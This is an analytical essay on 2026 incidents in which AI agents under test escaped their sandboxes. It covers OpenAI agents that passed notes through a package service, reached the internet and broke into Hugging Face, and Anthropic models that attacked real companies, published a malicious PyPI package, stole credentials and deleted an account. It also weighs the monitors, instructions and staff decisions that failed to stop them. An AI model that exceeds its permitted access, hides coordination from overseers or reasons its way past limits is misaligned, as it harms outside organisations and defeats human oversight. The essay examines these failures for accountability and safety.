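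Harm to outsiders is foreseeable for any sandbox, so describing the harm this broadly only helps in judging how much protection the test deserved. According to Fortune (2026), AI safety experts think the models may have crossed into a category for which OpenAI's own risk policy required a pause in development. OpenAI had therefore already written, before the test, that some hacking abilities would be extremely dangerous. It needed the test to learn whether a model had them, so it would have been prudent to design the test environment for a model that might.

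### What the critics would have built

The simplest proposal is to cut the sandbox off from the internet completely. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos recommends this in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, as does the researcher Martin Boone in Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026). This is harder than it sounds, because the sandbox only carries out actions, and the model that chooses them runs on other, much larger computers. The lab would have to isolate those computers too, or ensure that their link to the sandbox could not be used to reach anything else.

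Ji suggests flying engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there instead of running the test over the cloud. That would mean travel and delays whenever something needed fixing, and the lab would have to set aside expensive machines. She also wants a way to cut a model's network access by hand. This would be much cheaper, but somebody has to know when to use it, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after the main intrusion had ended.

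Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, objects to the package service itself. He told The Stack that agents should ask people, or other agents outside the sandbox, to put packages in a read-only location. Agents could not have left notes there. But with more than a thousand agents at work, human helpers would be slow, and a hacking agent might trick an AI helper. Since ExploitGym has a fixed list of tasks, OpenAI could probably have supplied most of the packages in advance. An agent that wanted an unusual tool would then have had to work without it, and its score might have been too low.

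For high-security tests, Keirstead also recommends a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so packages could come in but nothing could go out. But a diode is hardware, which makes it awkward for a lab that runs its sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud.

OpenAI's security tools did raise alerts, although Keirstead inferred in July that nobody had been monitoring the environment. But the tests lacked the monitors that read an agent's reasoning, which OpenAI was already using on many training runs and most of its internal coding. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Still, extending an existing monitor to the most dangerous tests would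 have cost far less than building a new data centre, and it would have worked without anyone knowing which flaw the agents would find.

Dan Guido complained that containment failed with the safeguards off, which suggests leaving some of them on. OpenAI could not have kept the classifiers that block hacking without spoiling the test, but it could have kept an instruction to attack the target and leave everything else alone. In OpenAI's later experiments, the standing instructions and surrounding software from its public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around the test. OpenAI did not have this figure in July, though it already gave these instructions to its customers' agents for this purpose. The instructions would not have been enough alone, because even a hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and one agent can find a way out.

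OpenAI's best reply is that every precaution makes a test less realistic, and that an unrealistic test is also dangerous. If an agent scores badly because it lacked a tool, the lab may release the model with protections that are too weak, putting the public at risk. OpenAI had kept its agents off the open internet, placed an intermediary between them and the package libraries, and tested the setup. Its critics knew which weak point to name because the escape had exposed it. Origo, too, concedes that experts find it easier to criticise after the event.

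This reply works against some of the proposals. An engineer in April could reasonably have decided against flights to a data centre, and the shared login turned out to matter less than it seems, because the agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had removed it. It also limits what OpenAI's later repairs can prove. OpenAI took Artifactory out of the research environment on 20 July and now puts two independent layers of network controls around high-risk work, at what it calls "significant cost and delays to frontier research". These changes show that a stricter design was possible, but a company naturally accepts more expense and delay once it has learned that a risk is larger than it thought.

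The reply is weakest on the decision to run hacking tests in the same environment as spreadsheet exercises. OpenAI already varied its network rules by type of work, so it could have kept the package service for ordinary training and given the hacking tests a local store of packages with no internet connection. That would have made the hacking tests slower and perhaps a little less realistic, without affecting the rest of its research.

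## OpenAI's warnings from May to July 2026: could or should it have acted sooner?

More than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's staff saw agents passing notes through the package service and agents reaching the internet without permission. From then on, the company had evidence of the problem and no longer needed to predict it. It decided how to respond several times, with different people making the decision each time.

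### What staff saw and what they decided

The trouble began on 8 May 2026, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to make the package service fetch the files, failed, and left a file of its own on the service. Four days later, another agent that was missing a different file left a note there asking whether anyone had it. More agents found the notes and added to them. By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach the internet.

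Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as some instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or what it decided. The message board stayed open until July.

On 26 June, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scan to the hacking test and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. They apparently didn't discover that the agents controlled the service, since OpenAI mentions evidence of that only from its next investigation.

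That investigation followed an outage late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the service. On 5 July responders found an account and programs that didn't belong there, which showed that somebody had gained administrator control. They took the service offline and cancelled the agents' logins. OpenAI had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

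The repair did not last long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the start of the earliest test runs at about 21:00 UTC that day. OpenAI's log shows an agent on the public internet about three hours later, at 00:06 UTC.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July and concerned a separate attack by its agents on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It might have taken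 much longer to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion if they had not also attacked OpenAI's systems.

### "Could have" and "should have"

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post summarising the report, published the same day, it makes the stronger claim that they "should have". Both sentences include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight".

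Press coverage confused the two sentences. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the "should have" sentence as if it came from the technical report. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says OpenAI admitted it should have spotted the problem sooner, but quotes the "could have" sentence as the admission. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, since neither sentence mentions prevention.

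"Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible. If your smoke alarm goes off while you're making toast, you could call the fire brigade, but nobody would blame you for opening a window instead. "Should have" means that the people who saw the signals were wrong not to act. A claimant's lawyer would much rather quote the blog post, because negligence depends on what the defendant should have done.

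The mention of hindsight weakens "should", though. Someone who says "with hindsight, I should have bought the other house" may mean only that the other house would have turned out better. They aren't admitting carelessness if the house they bought had damp hidden behind the wallpaper. On this reading, the two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

In the sentence just before it in the blog post, OpenAI makes a more damaging admission, that "weaknesses" in how it responded to early warning signs and passed them on contributed to the incident. That sentence doesn't mention hindsight, and a weakness in passing on warnings is a fault in the process as it stood at the time. OpenAI has not explained why the two accounts differ, and the reason may simply be that two people drafted them.

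Earlier action might not have prevented the attack. When OpenAI did respond, on 5 July, agents were back on the internet within three days. If staff had patched the service in May, agents might well have found another way out. Stopping the training would have been a more promising response, though a bigger and more expensive decision than a patch. The model that led the attack trained during the weeks when the message board was open. OpenAI later found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone, and that they did so more as training went on. If a team had looked into this in May, the model might have been less troublesome by July.

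### Pearl Harbor and the *Challenger*

Two classic studies give different explanations of why organisations miss warnings. *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, examines how Japan surprised the United States in December 1941, when American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. She concluded that the Americans had plenty of relevant information, but it was mixed with a great deal that was irrelevant or misleading. She called the pieces that pointed to the attack "signals" and the rest "noise", and argued that people can easily tell them apart only afterwards.

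In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where each ship was in Pearl Harbor. Today that looks like a request for a bombing map, but Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships in other ports. On the morning of the attack, radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching, and an officer told them not to worry because American bombers were due from roughly the same direction. The signals were also scattered among Army and Navy offices in Washington and Hawaii, so hardly anyone saw them together.

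The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber seals failed to close it in cold weather. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers had known since 1981 that gas was damaging seals of this kind, although the design allowed for no damage. The engineers studied the first case, concluded that the seals had some safety margin, and flew again. As more shuttles came home safely with damaged seals, they came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The engineers discussed the damage openly at official reviews.

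So Wohlstetter's analysts couldn't pick out the warning, whereas Vaughan's engineers saw it and got used to it. (The two accounts overlap. Vaughan also thought that investigators who read only the memos about seals see a clearer warning than the engineers did, who had many other problems to deal with.)

The decision of 27 June fits Vaughan's account better. From a single alert, the responders correctly worked out which test had caused it and what the agents were doing, so they had found the signal, but they let the test continue. A defence on Wohlstetter's lines would cover only part of what they found. Like the officer with the radar report, they may have had an innocent explanation for the network scan, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. That doesn't explain the message board, since OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, or why the agents were using the package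 service to get further into the network, which the sandbox was there to stop.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI's staff had got used to escapes. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, an anonymous employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and "we always try to patch them". The remark makes escapes sound like routine maintenance, and OpenAI treated them that way on 5 and 6 July, when it repaired the service and carried on.

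Vaughan also stressed the pressure of NASA's launch schedule, and OpenAI seems to have been under similar pressure. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times story, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

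These emails are better evidence than the Financial Times's anonymous recollections of earlier warnings, because the New York Times's reporters saw messages written before the break-in. They also concern monitoring, which the July tests lacked. But the story gives no exact dates and doesn't say that either employee predicted an escape. Its headline is also a little unfair, since the executives replied "no" rather than ignoring the employees, though the employees may have felt ignored. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously but recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

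Wohlstetter's account also has support. The Decoder cites a Reuters report, based on four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures, that the company often runs many tests at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. That helps explain why nobody noticed the break-in from 11 to 13 July, but it does less to explain the sightings in May and June, when somebody did look.

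Vaughan's account doesn't fit perfectly either. NASA's engineers spent more than four years getting used to damaged seals, and many of the same people reviewed them repeatedly. OpenAI's warnings came within six weeks, and nothing published shows that the responders in June knew about the sighting in May. If they didn't, they had seen the problem only once and couldn't have become used to it. The responders may have been used to escapes in general, but the evidence for that is mostly one anonymous remark.

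The restart on 7 July looks more like Pearl Harbor, because the leaders who needed to know about the message board didn't know about it, even though their colleagues did. Neither account can be tested for late May until OpenAI says what the team thought it was seeing and what it did next.

Which account is right affects who is to blame. If the warnings were lost in noise, the people who missed them have a good excuse. If staff had come to see escapes as routine, the people on call may still have an excuse, because they were doing what was normal where they worked. But that wouldn't excuse the company, just as the lack of radios on other tugs didn't excuse the tugs' owner in *The T. J. Hooper*.

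### How many similar alerts came to nothing?

The best evidence for deciding between these accounts would be the number of similar alerts that had proved harmless. OpenAI has not published it.

Suppose, for illustration, that pausing a test costs $100,000 in idle machines and delay, and that a break-in at another company does $50 million of damage. By Judge Hand's formula, a pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 500 chance (0.2%) of preventing a break-in. Responders in June had no record of a previous break-in, but they could have asked how many earlier alerts had passed without one. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has never happened in *n* similar cases, its probability is very likely below 3/*n*.

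After 2,000 harmless alerts, the chance that the next one would lead to a break-in is therefore probably below 3/2,000, or 0.15%, and letting the test continue was reasonable. After only 20, the responders could say only that the chance was probably below 15%, which is far too weak an assurance to justify continuing when a pause would disrupt so little. NASA had the same problem before *Challenger*'s last flight, when 24 shuttle missions had returned safely. By this rule, that record showed only that the risk of disaster was probably below one in eight.

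The rule works only if the cases are similar, and people could easily cheat by counting the wrong ones. If network scans are common, counting every scan would make the alert look routine. The fair comparison is with alerts that staff had investigated and traced to agents crossing the sandbox's limits, which were presumably much rarer. Even then, OpenAI was testing a new and more persistent model, so a record of harmless alerts with older models would have been less reassuring. Some alerts may also have seemed harmless only because nobody noticed the harm. DT Next reports that a later review at OpenAI found other, previously undetected cases of unauthorised internet access.

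OpenAI has examined millions of training and test runs since the incident, so it probably has the data for a count. Its published detection results can't replace one, because the company tuned its monitors to catch more of the behaviour its investigation had uncovered and then ran them over the old records. The results show what a monitor can find now, which is useful for preventing the next incident, but not what anyone could have seen in June.

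OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's riskier actions, on some of the runs involved in the break-in. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This result is a little more relevant because the reviewer existed before the incident, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it would have flagged harmless test runs. Without that figure, the result is hard to interpret, since a reviewer that flagged almost everything would also catch most dangerous actions. A better experiment would run the monitors, exactly as they were in June, on all of June's tests and count both the false alarms and the correct detections.

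None of this affects the staff sightings in May and June, which did not depend on any later tool. The responders' notes on those sightings might be even more useful than a count. If the responders wrote on 27 June that agents often did this and it never led anywhere, that would be strong evidence for Vaughan's account. If they instead wrote that the agents had no way of reaching the internet, they had simply made a mistake.

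OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders had confirmed that something was wrong after the alert of 27 June, so the new rule would have required a pause if that alert had counted as one of the most severe. Like the later repairs to the sandbox, this change doesn't prove that the old practice was careless. But OpenAI says that it also needed clearer rules about who can stop a test, so the staff on call in June may have had little guidance.

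### Does a company know what one team knows?

Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI itself says that "an internal team" observed this. Both descriptions are fair, but only the first suggests that the people who restarted the tests in July knew about it.

American law generally treats a company as knowing what an employee learns, if the information matters to that employee's job. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and let the jury add together what different employees knew, as if one person had known it all. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and a customer had avoided the reports by handing over several smaller cheques at once. Later courts have been wary of combining employees' knowledge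 to prove a guilty state of mind, which could matter in the lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of "willful blindness".

Between them, OpenAI's staff had all the relevant information. Whether OpenAI was at fault for not connecting it depends on how hard that would have been. On 5 July it should have been easy. The responders were investigating agents' misuse of the package service, and other staff had investigated agents' misuse of the same service only eight days earlier. Looking up earlier alerts about the affected system is an ordinary part of investigating a break-in and takes almost no effort. This criticism would hold even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

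The leaders have a partial excuse, because nobody seems to have told them and it was the Sunday of a holiday weekend. But their ignorance doesn't excuse the company, which had the missing information in its files.

The leaders also knew enough to be careful without hearing about the message board, because by 6 July it was clear that agents had taken over the sandbox's one permitted opening. Jake Williams had argued in July that the escape itself proved the sandbox was badly built. In August he made a much better argument, naming a precaution and a reason for it that people had at the time. He told IANS that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the service but did not add monitoring to catch the next attempt, which he called "nothing short of negligence".

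In its defence, OpenAI closed the known hole and tightened the service's rules within two days, which dealt with the weakness the agents had already used. But the agents had just shown that they could find an unknown flaw, so OpenAI had good reason to expect them to look for another. None of its listed repairs extended its existing monitors of agents' reasoning to these tests. On the published record, OpenAI *should* not have restarted the tests until those monitors covered them. The case against the decision of 27 June is nearly as strong, though the missing count of alerts could weaken it.

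### What the outside investigators could check

These judgments rest almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered mainly the week after the warnings. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. They saw only one from before OpenAI rebuilt the package service. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from the days between.

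The investigators also agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The agreement didn't cover the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the incident. METR is therefore a good source on how agents came to attack Hugging Face, but it can't explain why the staff on call let the June test continue or what the team in May did with its discovery. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but doesn't say whether those included its employees' decisions.

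Even within their week, the investigators had to rely on OpenAI in unusual ways. They could not question the main model involved. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting and editing choices partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions.

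In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that the company under investigation chose its investigators and decided what they saw. To its credit, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them much fuller data when they asked, and METR took no payment. But the additional data was about the agents, so it could not make up for the missing evidence about the staff.

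## Anthropic and its test contractor: an internet connection nobody knew was open

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. It halted the tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that a contractor called Irregular had built the test environment. A wrong setting had left it connected to the internet, so getting out took no skill.

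### What the models did

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but didn't say where it could look for the flag. The classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's released products were off, as OpenAI's had been.

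Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Four of the six came from one exercise, in which the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its simulated target, came across the real company's website and attacked that instead. It took login details and several hundred rows of data, and in at least one run it deleted a user's account. In July Anthropic considered this the most serious harm it had found.

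In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read that the fictional company's staff would install a certain software package, which didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and spent most of the session trying to open an account to publish it. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI's security system removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Mythos 5 used login details from the scanner to get into that company's database.

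In the sixth run, an unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to quit the exercise eight times, but the command for ending it didn't work. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

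Anthropic didn't discover the January break-in until August. The earliest of the other break-ins happened in April and went unnoticed until July. By 30 July Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected anything.

The first review had missed the January run because an AI-driven search overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests* (2026) had quoted Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking, on 31 July as saying he thought top AI companies had missed or kept quiet about other incidents. Most claims of foresight lack a dated record like this one.

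### A cheap check that nobody made

An engineer could have found the open connection by trying to load a public web page from inside the environment. Anthropic and Irregular therefore lack the excuse available to OpenAI, that nobody knew about the flaw its agents used to get out. The earlier calculation for a $5,000 check showed that such a check is worth making even if the chance of an open connection is tiny.

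The check would have had to be thorough, though. In the Opus 4.7 exercise, the model's own environment had a direct internet connection. The research model's machine had none, but the model reached the internet through the target machines, which were online. Mythos 5 used login details it found during the exercise. An engineer who tested only the model's own machine could therefore have missed some of the routes. Testing them all takes longer but is still routine, and Anthropic lists it among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

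The fault was not checking that the environment was closed. The check was needed because a model told to hack, with its safeguards off, may attack whatever it can reach. Both companies evidently accepted this beforehand, since they meant the environment to be closed. A break-in at a real company is the kind of outcome they were guarding against, whether the model used a malicious package or a weak password. They didn't have to foresee the use of PyPI, or an attempt to buy a phone number with somebody else's cryptocurrency, to know that the check was needed.

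Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, concedes that the company had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had already acted on the general danger. In April its security team had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work. But that effort missed tests of this kind, especially those run by contractors, and for most tests Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

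In hindsight, somebody could also easily have looked up the fictional company's name, kept the target running throughout the test, or made sure that the command for giving up worked. When Anthropic later gave the research model a clear way to end an impossible task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Critics should be wary of this list of precautions, because it comes from the accidents themselves. But the reason to check the connection did not depend on hindsight, since running the models without classifiers was safe only if the environment was closed.

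The best reply is that each company had good reason to trust the other. Irregular was a specialist that several leading labs used, and Anthropic is unlikely to have told Claude there was no internet access if it had doubted this. An open connection wasn't obviously wrong either. Some hacking tests allow limited internet access for realism, according to a source in Gold's (2026) *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames a misunderstanding, human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

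All this is probably true, and it answers an accusation of bad faith, but it is a poor answer to an accusation of carelessness. Two flatmates can each sincerely assume that the other has locked the front door, and so leave it unlocked. If some tests were supposed to be online and others weren't, a mix-up was more likely, which made checking more important. The companies also can't plead ignorance, as the anaesthetist in *Roe* did, because every engineer knows that a setting can be wrong.

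The instructions, though written in good faith, also made the mistake more dangerous because they gave a model that reached a real website some reason to think the site was part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). An order would still apply if the connection turned out to be open.

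It might not have been enough in a long run. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder to stay within the exercise. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The real run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. (Anthropic added the reminder to an attack that was already under way, so an order at the very beginning might work better.)

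### From an operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure, a mistake in how people had set up the tests, than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that Claude believed this.

By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had also behaved badly. It found "biased reasoning", where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and "recklessness", where it pursues the task even when that could do harm.

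Hindsight probably doesn't explain why Anthropic changed its mind between July and September, because it already knew the outcome in July. The main thing it had gained by September was a set of experiments.

In one, researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies labelled 79% of these results as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% in the original run. That suggests the evidence was fairly plain even to a reader who didn't know the answer. The gap overstates the bias, however. The operators had told the original model that it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason for doubt, and the fresh copies saw each result without that context. The copies also had to answer a direct question, while the original model often didn't discuss the matter.

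A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the evidence the model saw. Researchers replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real. With those signs, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload it.

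Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%.

The September diagnosis therefore rests mostly on better evidence, but Anthropic could have been more careful in July with the evidence it already had. In its first report, it noted that Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay" before persuading itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic had also published test results showing that Mythos 5 doesn't always write down what it is thinking. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

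One of the July conclusions looks like outcome bias in the model's favour, because Anthropic seems to have given the model credit for luck. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself after recognising a real company, and Anthropic took some encouragement from that. When researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, though it might have stopped later in the others.

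The new diagnosis was also less comfortable for Anthropic, since a contractor can share the blame for a wrong setting but not for how Anthropic trains its models. Still, it wasn't wholly against the company's interests, because Anthropic cites the incidents in support of its call to slow down AI development. The company identified a training decision it regrets. It had made two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises in respecting limits. There was weak evidence at the time that those exercises made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them much more usable. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation.

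Anthropic calls this choice a mistake due to "imperfect information". It was a defensible risk given what was known beforehand, though the lower score was a small warning and Anthropic gained mainly convenience.

None of this lets the sandbox's designers off. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been closed.

### Running the accident again

Researchers can rerun an AI model to see how often it does something, whereas the participants in the flood experiment had to guess how likely a flood was because a winter can't be repeated. Anthropic studied the models involved and also tested whether newer ones would have done the same.

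It gave several models the real transcripts, cut off just before a harmful step, and let them choose what to do next. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had settled on the malicious package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, its successor, Mythos 5.1, about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 every time. But in replays from the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. Each replay starts partway through an existing attack and records only the model's next step, so the results can't show whether the model would have started the attack itself.

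Anthropic built exercises in which another AI model, the auditor, simulates the surrounding computers and people. In the main exercise, the only way to get the flag is to go outside the permitted targets. Researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

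A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. But it doesn't show steady progress, because the older Opus 4.7 scored only 22%. Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model than one stage in a general improvement. Opus 4.7 also accounted for four of the seven bad runs, so a fairly low score isn't much reassurance.

Anthropic cautions against reading these percentages as rates for ordinary use, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had also written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Newer models score better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had a separate incident with Mythos 5, disagree about whether those models are better trained or just more aware of being tested.

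Anthropic also chose the exercise because something like it had already gone wrong. The 82% is the chance of harm once a model has an impossible task and a way to reach outsiders. Designers working before the event needed to know how likely it was that those conditions would arise at all:

P(harm) = P(connection open) × P(model gets stuck, if open) × P(harm, if open and stuck)

The simulation provides evidence about only the last term. Suppose, for illustration, that the connection is wrongly open in 1 run in 100, and that the model gets stuck in 1 in 20 of those. Harm would then follow in 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.041% of runs, or about 1 in 2,400. A reviewer who mistook the 82% for the risk the designers took would overstate that risk by a factor of 2,000.

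Simulating a past incident doesn't always reproduce it, though. Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its released models carried it out. Researchers had deliberately trained another model on exercises it could win by cheating, and that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

The 82% suggests that a lot depended on the connection being closed, because Mythos 5 was unlikely to restrain itself. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed that, so this finding doesn't make the original design more careless. Anyone who ran Mythos 5 the same way now would deserve serious criticism.

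### Six runs out of how many?

Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. After the wider scan, the count was seven in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower only because the larger total includes many records that had nothing to do with hacking tests.

Even the smaller total is a misleading measure of the sandbox. It counts runs in which Anthropic thought Claude *could* have got online, which may differ from the number in which a connection was actually open. The bad runs also weren't independent, since four of them involved the same exercise and the same confusing name.

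Someone judging the design should count environments instead of runs, since runs in the same environment share its settings. They should count how many environments had a wrong setting, and how many of those an ordinary check would have caught. The early version of Opus 4.6 got out in January by the same route that the research model used in April or later, so the opening was there for months, regardless of how many models failed to use it.

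Anthropic reported that when it examined recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found "various" wrong settings that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system. It doesn't say how many it found, but wrong settings were evidently not isolated events, though the attack through PyPI may have been.

Judging the models requires a different denominator, the number of runs in which a model could reach the internet and had run out of permitted things to try. Anthropic has not published that number either. Without it, nobody can tell whether the seven bad runs were seven out of ten or seven out of ten thousand, or whether the real models behaved anything like the simulated ones.

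### Who should have checked?

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models, Muse Spark, had broken into another company's systems during a test at Irregular. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said it had learned of the break-in from Irregular. Irregular told Gold that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed and that it involved no escape from a sandbox.

OpenAI had reported a similar case the day before, unconnected with Hugging Face. There too a fictional target had the same name as a real website, according to Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Google was the last to disclose. As Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports, Irregular regards all four labs' cases as one issue and says that it told them in late July. (Anthropic says that it found its own incidents and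 notified Irregular on 27 July.)

Meta's statement may well be right about the cause, but it doesn't explain why Meta hadn't tested the connection itself. Anthropic's reports are clearer about who did what. Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic wrote the instructions, ran its models without classifiers and had the transcripts, which it could have read much sooner. The command that failed when Opus 4.6 tried to give up was part of Anthropic's software. Irregular therefore seems mainly responsible for the open connection, and Anthropic seems at least as responsible as Irregular for nobody noticing it for so long. Judge Hand divided the loss in a similar way in *Carroll Towing*.

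Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible, but the words "as if" leave open who was responsible.

The tugs' owner in *The T. J. Hooper* argued that its practice was normal in the industry, and lost. The labs could make a similar argument, since four of them trusted the same contractor, but this precaution cost less than a radio on every tug. The labs also knew they were relying on a small firm. According to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, Irregular has about 35 employees, which makes Lahav's explanation about time pressure believable.

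Labs still have good reasons to use outside testers. Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the start-up Von, argues in Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* that companies don't want to assess their own work, and that few firms can do this kind of testing. But a lab that uses an outside tester can still check that the test environment is closed. Anthropic now requires its testers to confirm this before every test, to check that the task can be solved, and to monitor each run as it happens.

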